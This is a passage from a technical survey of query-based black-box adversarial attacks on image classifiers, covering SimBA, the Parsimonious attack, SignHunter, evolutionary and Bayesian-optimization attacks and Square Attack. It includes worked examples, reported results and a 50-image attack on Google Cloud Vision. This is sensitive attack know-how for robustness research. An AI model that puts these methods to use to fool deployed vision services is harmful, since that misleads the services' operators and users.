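The attack stops when the label changes. Here ε is the length of one step, not the perturbation bound, and Guo and colleagues set it to 0.2. In a targeted attack, SimBA keeps a change if it raises the target class's score.

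Suppose the cat's score is 0.600 and depends linearly on four pixel values, with slopes of 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Each direction changes one pixel, and the step size is 0.1.

| Pixel drawn | Score after adding 0.1 | Score after subtracting 0.1 | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.590 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.570 | not needed | +0.1 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.530 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.510 | −0.1 |

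Seven queries lower the score to 0.510. A step of the same total length along the exact gradient would lower it to 0.500.

If only one of the two steps along each direction, forward or backward, lowers the score, the attacker tries that step first half the time, so a direction takes 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5. The average can drop below 1.5 because sometimes both steps lower the score.

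### How the perturbation grows

After T directions, the perturbation is δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T, where each α is ε, −ε or 0. Its squared length is the sum of the squares α₁², α₂² and so on, plus products of different directions such as 2α₁α₂(q₁ · q₂). These products are all zero because the directions are perpendicular. Therefore

‖δ‖² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² ≤ Tε², and so ‖δ‖ ≤ √T · ε.

If SimBA keeps a change along every direction it tests, the perturbation's ℓ2 length reaches its upper limit, which is the step size times the square root of the number of steps. With a step size of 0.2, the length after 625 accepted steps is √625 × 0.2 = 5, a common ℓ2 bound on ImageNet. At 1.45 queries per step, that takes about 900 queries.

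Shorter steps can lower the score further within the same length limit, but they need more queries. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can take 2,500 steps before the perturbation's length reaches 5, four times as many as with ε = 0.2. To first order, each step lowers the score half as much, so the total drop doubles.

SimBA's steps all have the same length, however steep the slope. If the slopes are roughly normally distributed, their average size is 0.8 times their root mean square, and after T steps on an image with d values, the perturbation's cosine with the gradient is about 0.8 · √(T/d). For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, 625 steps use about 900 queries and give a cosine of 0.05. Using the same number of queries for antithetic pairs would give 0.055. On a linear loss, SimBA's test is therefore no more informative per query than an ordinary gradient estimate. Its practical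 advantages are that it moves the image immediately and tests the step it will take. A good choice of directions can also improve it a great deal.

### Cosine patterns instead of single pixels

The simplest basis has one direction for each colour value of each pixel. Guo and colleagues also tried a basis of cosine waves from the discrete cosine transform.

The transform rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of waves. It uses four waves for a row of four pixels, ranging from a constant to one that changes sign at every pixel. For example, the gradient over such a row might be (−0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3).

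| Wave | Values | Slope of the loss along it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | −0.10 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65) | −0.54 |
| 2 | (0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50) | 0.00 |
| 3 | (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27) | 0.01 |

Each wave has length 1, and the four are perpendicular to each other. The gradient changes smoothly along the row, so waves 0 and 1 contain almost all of it. An attacker who tests only those two loses almost nothing, whereas two pixels picked at random would contain half the gradient's squared length on average.

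In two dimensions, each pattern is a horizontal wave multiplied by a vertical one. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 such patterns per colour. JPEG compression uses the same transform because most of a photograph's visible content lies in the slow waves, which are called low frequencies. SimBA's cosine version starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 patterns, and adds more once it has tried them all.

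The choice of one eighth comes from Guo, Frank and Weinberger's *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018). They added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often ResNet-50 changed its label. Noise limited to the lowest eighth changed the label most often, and unrestricted noise did so least often. They also ran the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack restricted to low frequencies. The lengths below are calculated from the mean squared errors they report.

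| Frequencies kept in each direction | Dimensions | Success rate | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 224 | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Lowest 28 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| Lowest 14 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| Lowest 7 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

With 28 frequencies, the attack still succeeds on every image, but the perturbations are longer. With seven, it fails on almost half the images even though it has the exact gradient.

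In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted white-box and transfer attacks to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, using the same number each time. Low frequencies always did best, so their advantage doesn't come only from reducing the number of dimensions. Against an undefended classifier, though, the white-box attack did better with no frequency restriction. This doesn't count against using cosines in SimBA, because a white-box attacker already has the gradient and gains nothing from a shorter search.

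On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that a step one way or the other lowered the true class's score for 98% of the cosine directions they sampled, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. For a direction with slope s and curvature c, neither step of size ε lowers the score if |s| is less than εc/2, because the curvature raises the score by more than the slope can lower it. Testing such a direction uses two queries and gains nothing. Cosine directions tend to have steeper slopes, so fewer of them fall below that threshold.

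Saving the first test image as an ordinary image file would erase a cosine step, just as it would erase ZOO's tiny steps. A cosine step of 0.2 changes each value in a 224 × 224 image by at most 0.0018, which is less than half a level. A pixel step of the same length changes a single value by 51 levels.

### Results on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, trying up to 10,000 directions per image in untargeted attacks and 30,000 in targeted ones. The untargeted attack took a median of 944 queries with pixel directions and 582 with cosine directions. The targeted attack took a median of 7,038 queries with pixel directions and 4,854 with cosine directions.

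Their aggregate table gives means. Each cell below lists mean queries, mean ℓ2 length and success rate.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | 28,174; 8.27; 85.4% | 20,614; 11.39; 98.7% |
| Bandit, time and tile priors | 5,251; 5.00; 80.5% | – |
| AutoZOOM (on Inception v3) | – | 13,525; 26.74; 100% |
| SimBA, pixels | 1,665; 3.98; 98.6% | 7,899; 9.53; 100% |
| SimBA, cosines | 1,283; 3.06; 97.8% | 8,824; 7.04; 96.5% |

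SimBA needs the fewest queries and produces the shortest perturbations, but the attacks it was compared with probably did worse than they could have. Evolution strategies took more queries and failed more often in untargeted attacks than in targeted ones, although untargeted attacks are easier. Ilyas and colleagues designed that attack to stay within an ℓ∞ bound, not to keep the ℓ2 length short. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the bandit attack on a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 bound of 5, it took a mean of 939 queries and succeeded on 93.2% of images. SimBA's threefold lead over the bandit attack may therefore come mostly from the settings.

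In targeted attacks, the cosine version has a lower median query count than the pixel version but a higher mean, because a few images take a very large number of queries. Guo and colleagues write that the cosine version failed on about 2.5% of targeted images after 60,000 queries, though the 96.5% success rate in their table implies 3.5%. The pixel version failed on none. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to the restriction to low frequencies. But the attack keeps adding frequencies, and 30,000 directions are enough to cover the lowest 100 of the 224 frequencies both horizontally and vertically. Some failures may instead come from early steps that the attack could not revise.

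Cosine directions give no advantage on small images. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the median attack took 297 queries with pixel directions and 312 with cosine directions. Sharma and colleagues also found that their low-frequency results did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose 32 × 32 images have few frequencies.

### Looking for a better basis

Guo and colleagues suggested that another basis might work even better. An obvious candidate is the principal components of gradients, which Lord and colleagues compared with GFCS. SimBA worked clearly better with these directions than with single pixels, and also better than with the principal components of the photographs. But they generally worked no better than cosines, which were sometimes slightly better.

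Lord and colleagues conclude that cosines, with a well-chosen number of frequencies, may already be about as good as any fixed list can be.

### Steps that the attack cannot undo

Andriushchenko and colleagues object that SimBA's steps are small and that it can't undo a bad one. Suppose the attack raises one pixel value by 0.2 because this slightly lowers the cat's score. Several hundred steps later, the rest of the image has changed and the same increase now raises the score. Every unused direction is perpendicular to that pixel's direction, so no later step can reverse the change, and it still counts toward the allowed length. Returning used directions to the list would solve this, but repeated steps in one direction could then make the total change exceed the √T · ε limit.

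*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) introduces PPBA, which can revisit every cosine pattern. At each query, it raises, lowers or leaves alone each pattern, and keeps the combined change if the loss falls. It chooses among the three options in proportion to how often each has helped. If raising a pattern has helped in 75% of trials, leaving it alone in 50% and lowering it in 25%, the next draw raises it with probability 0.75/1.5 = 50%. On Inception v3, PPBA needed at least 11% fewer queries than SimBA's cosine version, evolution strategies or the bandit attack. Unlike SimBA, PPBA also changes many patterns at once and uses past results, so the saving doesn't show how much undoing steps helps.

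Another problem is that SimBA's loss only rewards lowering the true class's score, so the freed probability may spread over many classes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) lets SimBA run briefly, then makes it raise the score of whichever wrong class then has the highest score. With an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and up to 10,000 directions, this increased the success rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%, while aiming for a random wrong class reduced it to 14%. Across five classifiers, the gain from the paper's method was smaller, from 67% to 75%.

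In the ResNet-50 runs, SimBA always changed the prediction to the class that scored second on the original image, so an attacker could target that class from the start. The margin loss would probably work about as well, and an attacker who sees all the scores can compute it without extra queries.

### Tests with a fixed bound

SimBA does not limit the size of its perturbation, which complicates comparisons. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it without a bound and counted a success only if the final perturbation's length was below 5. By that rule, the cosine version failed on 35.5% of images against Inception v3. Lord and colleagues object to judging SimBA afterwards by a limit it was not designed for. In their own tests, they project the image back within the bound after each step. An attacker who knew the bound could also have chosen shorter steps.

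Single-pixel steps are poorly suited to an ℓ∞ bound. With a bound of 0.05, each accepted step changes one value by at most 0.05, and 10,000 queries can test only about 6,900 of the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 image. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) retested SimBA with this bound and query budget in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. It succeeded on 84.8% of images on Inception v3, with a median of 1,021 queries, and 80.4% on ViT-B/16, a transformer, with a median of 690. Their own attack succeeded on at least 99% of images on both models, with medians of 66 and 79 queries respectively. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255, SimBA succeeded on 99.8% of images, with a median of 116 queries.

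### Google Cloud Vision

Guo and colleagues also ran SimBA on 50 images against Google Cloud Vision. The service doesn't return a score for every label, so they minimized the highest score among the original top three labels and counted a success when all three no longer appeared in the output. The attack succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per image at the time. A label-only attack that used low frequencies reached 25%. Ilyas and colleagues had shown only single examples on this service, so this result is much better evidence that it was vulnerable.

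However, this goal was easier than getting a picture of skiers labeled as a dog. In the published example, the top labels for a picture of camera equipment changed from "camera accessory" to "weapon" and "gun", but the service had already given the original picture those two labels, with scores of 53% and 61%.

An operator who compares incoming queries could stop such an attack early, because consecutive test images differ by only a step or two. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes such a detector and tests it on several attacks, including SimBA. On average, the detector identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. SimBA's lowest median on ImageNet in the original tests was 582 queries.

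## Attacks that choose a plus or minus sign for each block of pixels

SimBA changes an image one direction at a time, while another group of attacks changes every colour value by ε, the most an ℓ∞ bound allows, from the start and searches only for the right signs. The allowed perturbations form a box with one dimension per colour value, and a perturbation with +ε or −ε in every position is a corner of that box.

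### Why corners work

If the loss is linear, one of the corners is always a best perturbation. The change in loss is g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where g is the gradient and δ is the perturbation. Each term depends on only one value of δ, so the attacker can minimize each term separately by choosing −ε where the slope is positive and +ε where it is negative. For the earlier four-pixel image, with slopes of 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the best signs are (−, +, −, −). They lower the margin by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, from 0.030 to −0.015.

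A neural network's loss is curved, so the best point can lie inside the box rather than on its boundary. Suppose changing one value by z makes the loss 0.30 − 0.2z + 5z². The loss is lowest at z = 0.02, where it is 0.298. At the limits of +0.05 and −0.05, it is 0.3025 and 0.3225, both worse than the 0.30 with no change.

An interaction between pixels, such as the term 4z₁z₂, is still linear in each value when the other is fixed, so some corner remains optimal. But the best sign for one pixel depends on the sign of the other, so the attacker can't choose them separately.

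Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 and found that most of the final pixel changes were at +ε or −ε, with similar results on ImageNet. This is partly because PGD takes equal-sized steps, which push a pixel's value to the limit if its gradient keeps the same sign. The experiment shows that perturbations made up entirely of +ε and −ε changes are good ones to search, but not that perturbations with values between those limits are worse.

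### The Parsimonious attack

An Inception v3 input allows 2^268,203 corners, each a choice of +ε or −ε for every color value of every pixel, so Moon and colleagues begin with large blocks. They describe a corner by the set S of blocks that get +ε, with all other blocks getting −ε. F(S) is the resulting cross-entropy, which the attack tries to raise. The gain of a block is the change in F from adding that block to S.

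1. Divide a 256 × 256 perturbation into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, separately for each colour. This gives 192 blocks, all starting at −ε. Every query enlarges the perturbation to the size of the image.
2. Take 64 blocks and measure the gain of each with one query. Add blocks to S in order of gain, as long as the gain is positive.
3. Test whether removing any of these blocks from S raises the loss, and remove those that do. Then go on to the next 64 blocks.
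4. Split every block into four, each of which keeps its parent's sign, and repeat with the smaller blocks.

Adding one block can change the gains of the others, but remeasuring them all would take too many queries. The attack therefore remeasures only the block at the top of the list. Suppose three blocks have gains of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. After adding the first, the attack finds that the second block's gain has dropped to 0.03. That is still above 0.01, so it adds the second block without remeasuring the third.

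The table gives Moon and colleagues' results. The targeted attacks and the first two untargeted attacks were against Inception v3. The CIFAR-10 classifier was adversarially trained.

| Setting | Query budget | Success | Mean queries | Median queries | Bandit success | White-box PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 10,000 | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 94.9% | 99.9% |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 10,000 | 81.3% | 2,141 | 1,249 | 72.4% | 99.5% |
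| Targeted, ε = 0.05 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 | 92.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 20,000 | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 38.6% | 47.2% |

Measuring the first gains of all 192 blocks takes 192 queries, and the checks add more. The median untargeted attack at ε = 0.05 took 237 queries, so it probably succeeded before splitting any blocks. The attack's lead over PGD on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much, since PGD ran for only 20 steps.

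The attack also has just one setting, the initial block size, and its success rate stayed high when Moon and colleagues changed this from 32 to 64 or 128. The bandit attack's results varied more with its settings. An attack that is less sensitive to its settings would be useful to someone who can't try them out on the target first.

### Submodularity and its guarantee

Leaving the third block unchecked is safe only if the gain from adding a block never grows as S grows. A function with this form of diminishing returns is called submodular, meaning that for any set A contained in a larger set B, adding a new block to A gains at least as much as adding it to B.

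A linear loss meets the condition with equality, because each block's gain is the same whatever S contains. Cross-entropy doesn't meet it, even for a very simple classifier. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixels z₁ and z₂, each −1 or 1, and a loss of ln(1 + e^(z₁ + z₂)).

| Pixels at +1 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 |
| One | 0.69 |
| Both | 2.13 |

Raising the second pixel gains 0.57 if the first is at −1 but 1.43 if the first is at +1, so the returns increase. The search still finds the best corner here because both gains are positive. The logit behind this loss is linear in the pixels, so if the attacker used a logit margin instead, the gain from one pixel would not depend on the other. A deep network is harder to search because two flips may help only in combination, and a search that tests one flip at a time can miss them.

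For submodular functions that are never negative, a known theorem covers a local search that continues until no single addition or removal helps. Either the final S or its opposite, with every sign reversed, then reaches at least a third of the highest possible F. Moon and colleagues extend the theorem to functions that are nearly submodular:

the better of the two ≥ (F(best) + ξλ) / 3.

λ is zero or negative and measures the worst violation by any pair of blocks. In the two-pixel example, it is 0.57 − 1.43 ≈ −0.87. The factor ξ counts pairs of blocks, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. Suppose S and the best set each contain half of the 192 blocks and share half of their members. Then ξ is 9,168, and a violation of 0.001 subtracts about 9.2 from F(best). A cross-entropy of 9.2 corresponds to a true-class probability of 0.0001, so the bound would guarantee almost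 nothing.

The attack also stops the search early, after one pass of additions and one of removals for each group of 64 blocks. Even reaching a third of the highest possible cross-entropy wouldn't guarantee a wrong label. The theorem is better seen as motivation for the method than as a guarantee about real classifiers. Moon and colleagues' direct test on 100 CIFAR-10 images is more convincing. Adding blocks greedily reached about the same loss as white-box PGD, and the full local search reached a slightly higher loss.

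### SignHunter

The Parsimonious attack uses its first 64 queries to measure blocks one by one. *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020) introduced SignHunter, which makes its largest changes first. It starts with any list of signs and flips all of them, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on down to single values. Each flip takes one query, and the attack keeps it if the loss improves.

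In this example, the loss is linear, and eight pixel values have slopes of −0.6, −0.2, −0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.4. The margin starts at 0.08 and ε is 0.05.

| Query | Signs tested | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + + + + + | 0.07 | starting signs |
| 2 | − − − − − − − − | 0.09 | undo |
| 3 | − − − − + + + + | 0.17 | undo |
| 4 | + + + + − − − − | −0.01 | keep |

The label changes at the fourth query, although two of the eight signs are still wrong. If the attack continued, queries 5 to 8 would try flipping each of the four pairs of signs, and none of these flips would lower the margin. Queries 9 to 16 would try flipping each sign on its own, which would correct the fourth and seventh signs and lower the margin to −0.05, the lowest possible.

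Testing single values from the start would recover all eight signs in nine queries instead of 16, but the label wouldn't change until the seventh query. Flipping a group leads to one decision for all its values, and each value counts in proportion to the size of its slope. If the slopes within a group mostly favour the same decision, early flips give the correct signs to the values that account for most of the total slope size.

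The first version of the paper, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), proves that 2^⌈log₂(n) + 1⌉ queries recover all n signs. After that many queries, SignHunter is at least as effective as a single step of size ε using the signs of the exact gradient. The proof assumes that differences in loss accurately reflect the slopes. Because SignHunter uses the full ε as its step, this assumption requires the loss to be close to linear across the whole box.

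The bound is 16 queries for eight values and 1,048,576 for an Inception v3 image. The larger figure is about 105 times the usual budget of 10,000 queries, while testing the image's values one by one would take 268,204. Even if each query returned the exact number of wrong signs, recovering every sign would take at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries, or about 14,900 for this image. An attack limited to 10,000 queries therefore has to succeed with many signs still wrong.

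On Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and that budget, SignHunter failed on 2% of 1,000 images and took a mean of 579 queries on the rest. In the same test, the bandit attack failed on 7% and took a mean of 1,010. The early flips cause errors even in an ImageNet classifier defended with adversarial training. With ε = 0.0625, 20 queries raised its error rate from 26.7% to 40.6%, and 1,000 queries raised it to 90.8%.

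SignHunter is less suited to an ℓ2 bound because it has to spread the change evenly and can't concentrate it on the pixels with the steepest slopes. With a bound of 5, it failed on 23% of ImageNet images, compared with 11% for the bandit attack.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also report that SignHunter is 3.8 times less prone to failure than the best competing attacks, averaged over three datasets and both norms. This figure is large partly because the competing attacks did poorly on MNIST. With ε = 0.3, SignHunter fooled the classifier on every digit, using a mean of about 12 queries, while the best competing attack failed on 63% of the digits. Bhagoji and colleagues' one-step attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at the same bound, though on a different classifier. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the competing attacks on an artificial loss function, which may explain why those attacks did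 so much worse than Bhagoji and colleagues' attack.

### Evolutionary attacks

An evolutionary attack makes random changes to one or more candidate images and builds on those with the best losses. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) applies this to tiles of pixels. Its simplest method keeps one candidate and adds random noise to it. If the loss improves, the attack keeps the result and doubles the size of the noise. Otherwise it divides the size by about 1.19, so four failures undo the doubling from one success. Another method, CMA-ES, also learns which changes tend to succeed together.

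Meunier and colleagues test two ways of staying within the bound. The continuous version passes each tile's value through a smooth function that keeps it between −ε and +ε. The corner version adjusts each tile's probability of being +ε rather than −ε.

The table gives their results on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and 50 tiles. "Diagonal" means a form of CMA-ES that uses less computation and adapts each tile's step size separately. The budget was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

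| Attack | Untargeted success | Median queries | Targeted success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, continuous | 99.2% | 259 | 100% | 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, continuous | 98.7% | 191 | 94.0% | 3,797 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, corners | 97.4% | 38 | 64.2% | 4,619 |
| Parsimonious | 98.4% | 222 | 100% | 5,116 |

The corner version needs very few queries for a typical untargeted attack but fails on more images. Meunier and colleagues attribute the failures to searching only corners. But the Parsimonious attack also searches only corners, and it succeeded on every image in the targeted test. Corners therefore appear to be enough for this classifier and bound, a question Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had left open. The failures more likely come from how the corner version chooses among corners.

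The median is low because the evolutionary attack's first queries are close to random, so on many images it succeeds before the search has any effect. Meunier and colleagues found that adding +ε or −ε at random to each tile of an image often fools an ImageNet classifier on the first try.

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used a genetic algorithm, which isn't restricted to corners. It keeps a population of six images. In each generation it carries over the best one and creates each of the others by combining pixel values from two parents, with better images more likely to become parents. It then adds random changes and clips the result to the bound.

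In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and a limit of one million queries, GenAttack succeeded on all 100 images, using a median of 11,081 queries. Without its smaller search space and adaptive settings, the median was 97,493. The natural evolution strategies attack had almost the same median as GenAttack, though Alzantot and colleagues stress the comparison with ZOO, which needed 237 times as many queries.

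GenAttack also succeeded on 95% of images against a defence that reduces the number of colour levels, compared with 8% for ZOO. Alzantot and colleagues attribute the difference to GenAttack's avoidance of gradients. The size of the changes is probably as important, since reducing the colour levels erases ZOO's tiny steps but not GenAttack's much larger ones.

### Bayesian optimization with 200 queries

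Like GRAPE, Bayesian optimization fits a Gaussian process to all earlier results, which makes it suitable for very small query budgets. It then queries the point with the highest expected improvement, the average of max(h − h*, 0), where h is the model's uncertain prediction of the objective at that point and h* is the best value so far. A point can score well because its predicted value is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

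Bayesian optimization works poorly in high dimensions. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019) therefore search for perturbations of 48 to 972 values and enlarge each value into a square tile. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks with ε = 0.05 and at most 200 queries, with the median number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

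| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 74.2% (6) | 81.6% (6) | 63.0% (6) |
| Parsimonious | 72.3% (73) | 70.8% (73) | 60.2% (74) |
| Bandit | 56.6% (20) | 66.4% (16) | 62.1% (20) |

The attack begins with five random perturbations, so a median of six means that at least half of the successes came when the model had no more than five results to learn from. Five results give little information about a space of 48 or more dimensions. The random perturbations come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and clipping them to 0.05 puts about 96% of the values at +ε or −ε. Much of the early success therefore probably comes from the same weakness to random tiles that Meunier and colleagues found. The Parsimonious attack's median of 73 is mostly due to the 64 queries it uses to measure its first group of blocks.

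The model may contribute more to the later successes, but Shukla and colleagues found that its advantage disappears with budgets above 1,000 queries, where the Parsimonious and bandit attacks both did better.

Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, apply the approach to targeted attacks, where a random pattern is much less likely to succeed by chance. They make the problem easier for the model by assuming that the objective is a sum of functions, each depending on only a few of the values, and they learn the grouping from the queries. The attack also chooses the size of the small perturbation for each image by fitting a separate model to the same queries at each candidate size and picking the size whose model best explains the results. They report success rates comparable to those of earlier attacks under an ℓ∞ bound, while using two to five times fewer queries.

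## Square Attack, a random search with square patches

Square Attack also searches the corners of the ℓ∞ box. Andriushchenko and colleagues built it on random search, a method Rastrigin introduced in 1963, which keeps a random change only if it improves the objective. The attack uses no fixed grid of blocks, population of candidates or model of the loss. It differs from other attacks in the changes it proposes, which are square patches.

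### The ℓ∞ version

The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, every value of a colour channel changes by +ε or −ε, with a random sign for each channel. If the stripes don't fool the classifier, each iteration goes as follows:

1. Take the side h of the next square from a fixed schedule.
2. Place the square at a random position inside the image.
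3. Draw one random sign for each colour channel, and add +2ε or −2ε to all of that channel's values inside the square.
4. Clip every value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
5. Query the result, and keep it if its margin loss is lower than the best so far.

Within each channel, a square sets all the values it covers to ε above their originals, or all to ε below, regardless of earlier changes. For example, suppose a value was 0.50 in the original image and ε is 0.05. If the value is now 0.45, adding 0.10 brings it to 0.55. If it is already 0.55, adding 0.10 gives 0.65, which is clipped back to 0.55. Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, so the attack can reverse a bad step, which SimBA can't.

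The earlier four-pixel image can serve as an example. Its slopes are 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, its margin is 0.030, and ε = 0.05. A "square" here is two neighbouring pixels.

| Query | Change proposed | Signs | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes | + − + − | 0.055 | start |
| 2 | Pixels 1 and 2 to − | − − + − | 0.015 | keep |
| 3 | Pixels 3 and 4 to + | − − + + | 0.035 | discard |
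| 4 | Pixels 2 and 3 to + | − + + − | −0.005 | keep, label changes |

The earlier pairing of pixel 1 with 2 and pixel 3 with 4 works like a fixed grid, and it couldn't bring the margin below 0.005. The attack succeeds here because its last pair includes one pixel from each block of that grid.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replace the margin loss with cross-entropy on the target class, because the margin loss took more queries. They suspect that the highest-scoring other class keeps changing during the attack, so that changes to the image aimed at one class cancel changes aimed at another.

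### How the squares shrink

The schedule has one setting, p, the share of the image that the first square covers. On an image w pixels wide, the side is √(p · w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p eight times. For a 224-pixel image and p = 0.05, this gives:

| From iteration | Share of the image | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
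| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Most untargeted attacks on undefended classifiers end before they get far down this table. On ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, the median attack took 11 queries and the mean was 73. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half the images. Smaller squares matter more under a tighter bound. With ε = 4/255, the median on ResNet-50 rose to 213 queries and the mean to 652.

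The choice of p is not critical. For values from 0.0125 to 0.4, the attack on ResNet-50 never failed at ε = 0.05 and averaged fewer than 140 queries.

### The ℓ2 version

Under an ℓ2 bound, a larger change in one part of the image leaves less for the rest. The attack therefore keeps the perturbation's ℓ2 norm at the limit and redistributes the perturbation across the image. In each iteration, it picks two random windows of side h, sets the perturbation in the second to zero, and uses the freed norm to strengthen the perturbation in the first.

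Suppose that in one colour channel the perturbation has length 0.3 in the first window and 0.4 in the second, and the windows don't overlap. After the move, the first window's perturbation has length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the sum of squares is the same as before. If clipping to valid pixel values shortened the whole perturbation earlier, the attack divides the missing squared length equally among the three channels. If 0.33 is missing, each channel gets 0.11, and the first window's perturbation in this channel has length √(0.25 + 0.11) = 0.6.

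In the first window, the attack scales the old perturbation and a new pattern to equal length and adds them. The pattern has two peaks of opposite sign, side by side or one above the other, and its values shrink with distance from each peak. A 5 × 5 block with a single peak would have the value 1.36 at its centre, 0.36 in the ring around it and 0.11 in the outer ring. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful ℓ2 perturbations tend to concentrate on a few places. The starting perturbation is a 5 × 5 grid of such patterns. Because p is 0.1, windows on a 224-pixel image start with a side of 71 pixels.

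The second peak adds little. With an ℓ2 bound of 5 on ResNet-50, the attack took a mean of 616 queries with two peaks and 650 with one. Giving every pixel of the pattern its own random sign raised the mean to 1,050 queries and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%. The starting pattern matters less, as four other starting points and patterns gave means between 650 and 696.

### The argument from convolutional filters

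At each position in an image, a filter in the first layer of a convolutional network multiplies the values in a small window of s × s pixels by fixed weights and adds up the products. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the filter's output at any position can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights that fall on changed pixels. This limit is highest when the whole window lies inside the changed region.

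An attacker who may change k pixels should therefore choose the shape that contains the most complete windows. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this shape is a square, or as close to a square as k allows. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10, and a 2 × 18 rectangle contains none.

The proof concerns how much a filter's output could change, and a large possible change does not guarantee a wrong label. To reach the limit, each pixel's change must have the same sign as the filter's weight there, but the attack uses one sign for the whole square. Many filters detect edges and have weights that roughly cancel, such as −1, 0 and 1. A uniformly coloured square hardly changes such a filter's output except where the filter's window crosses the square's border. The proof also considers only the first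 layer. ResNet-50's first filters are 7 × 7, and from iteration 4,000 onwards the squares are too small to contain one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels. It succeeded on every image and needed an average of 48 to 86 queries, depending on the network, so it doesn't depend on ordinary filters.

The Square Attack paper separately justifies using one sign per channel by the similarity between neighbouring gradients, which the bandit attack's tiles also rely on. Suppose the gradient is the same at all 2,500 pixels in a 50 × 50 square. With a shared sign, the loss changes by 2,500 times the effect of one pixel. With independent signs, most of the changes cancel, and the loss changes on average by only about 40 times that effect. The shared sign is wrong half the time, but then the attack discards the square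 and has lost only one query.

### What the convergence result covers

The paper also proves that a random search of this kind reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. When proposals average to zero, about half of them go downhill, and the search discards the rest. To first order, each step therefore lowers the loss on average by half the typical size of the change it proposes, and curvature takes away part of that gain. Adding up T steps of length proportional to γ/√T gives

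smallest average gradient length ≤ 2/(γa√T) · (total drop in loss + γ²bK/2).

Here K limits how fast the gradient can change, b limits the squared length of the proposals, and a is the smallest average overlap between the proposals and any direction. Halving the bound on the gradient's size takes four times as many steps.

The actual attack fails the condition on a. If the gradient is a checkerboard of equal positive and negative slopes, a uniformly coloured square with an even side doesn't change the loss to first order, so a would have to be zero. (The paper's formula, (−1)^(kl) at row k and column l, doesn't sum to zero over a 2 × 2 square, but (−1)^(k+l) does.) The proof therefore covers a variant in which every value in the square gets its own random sign.

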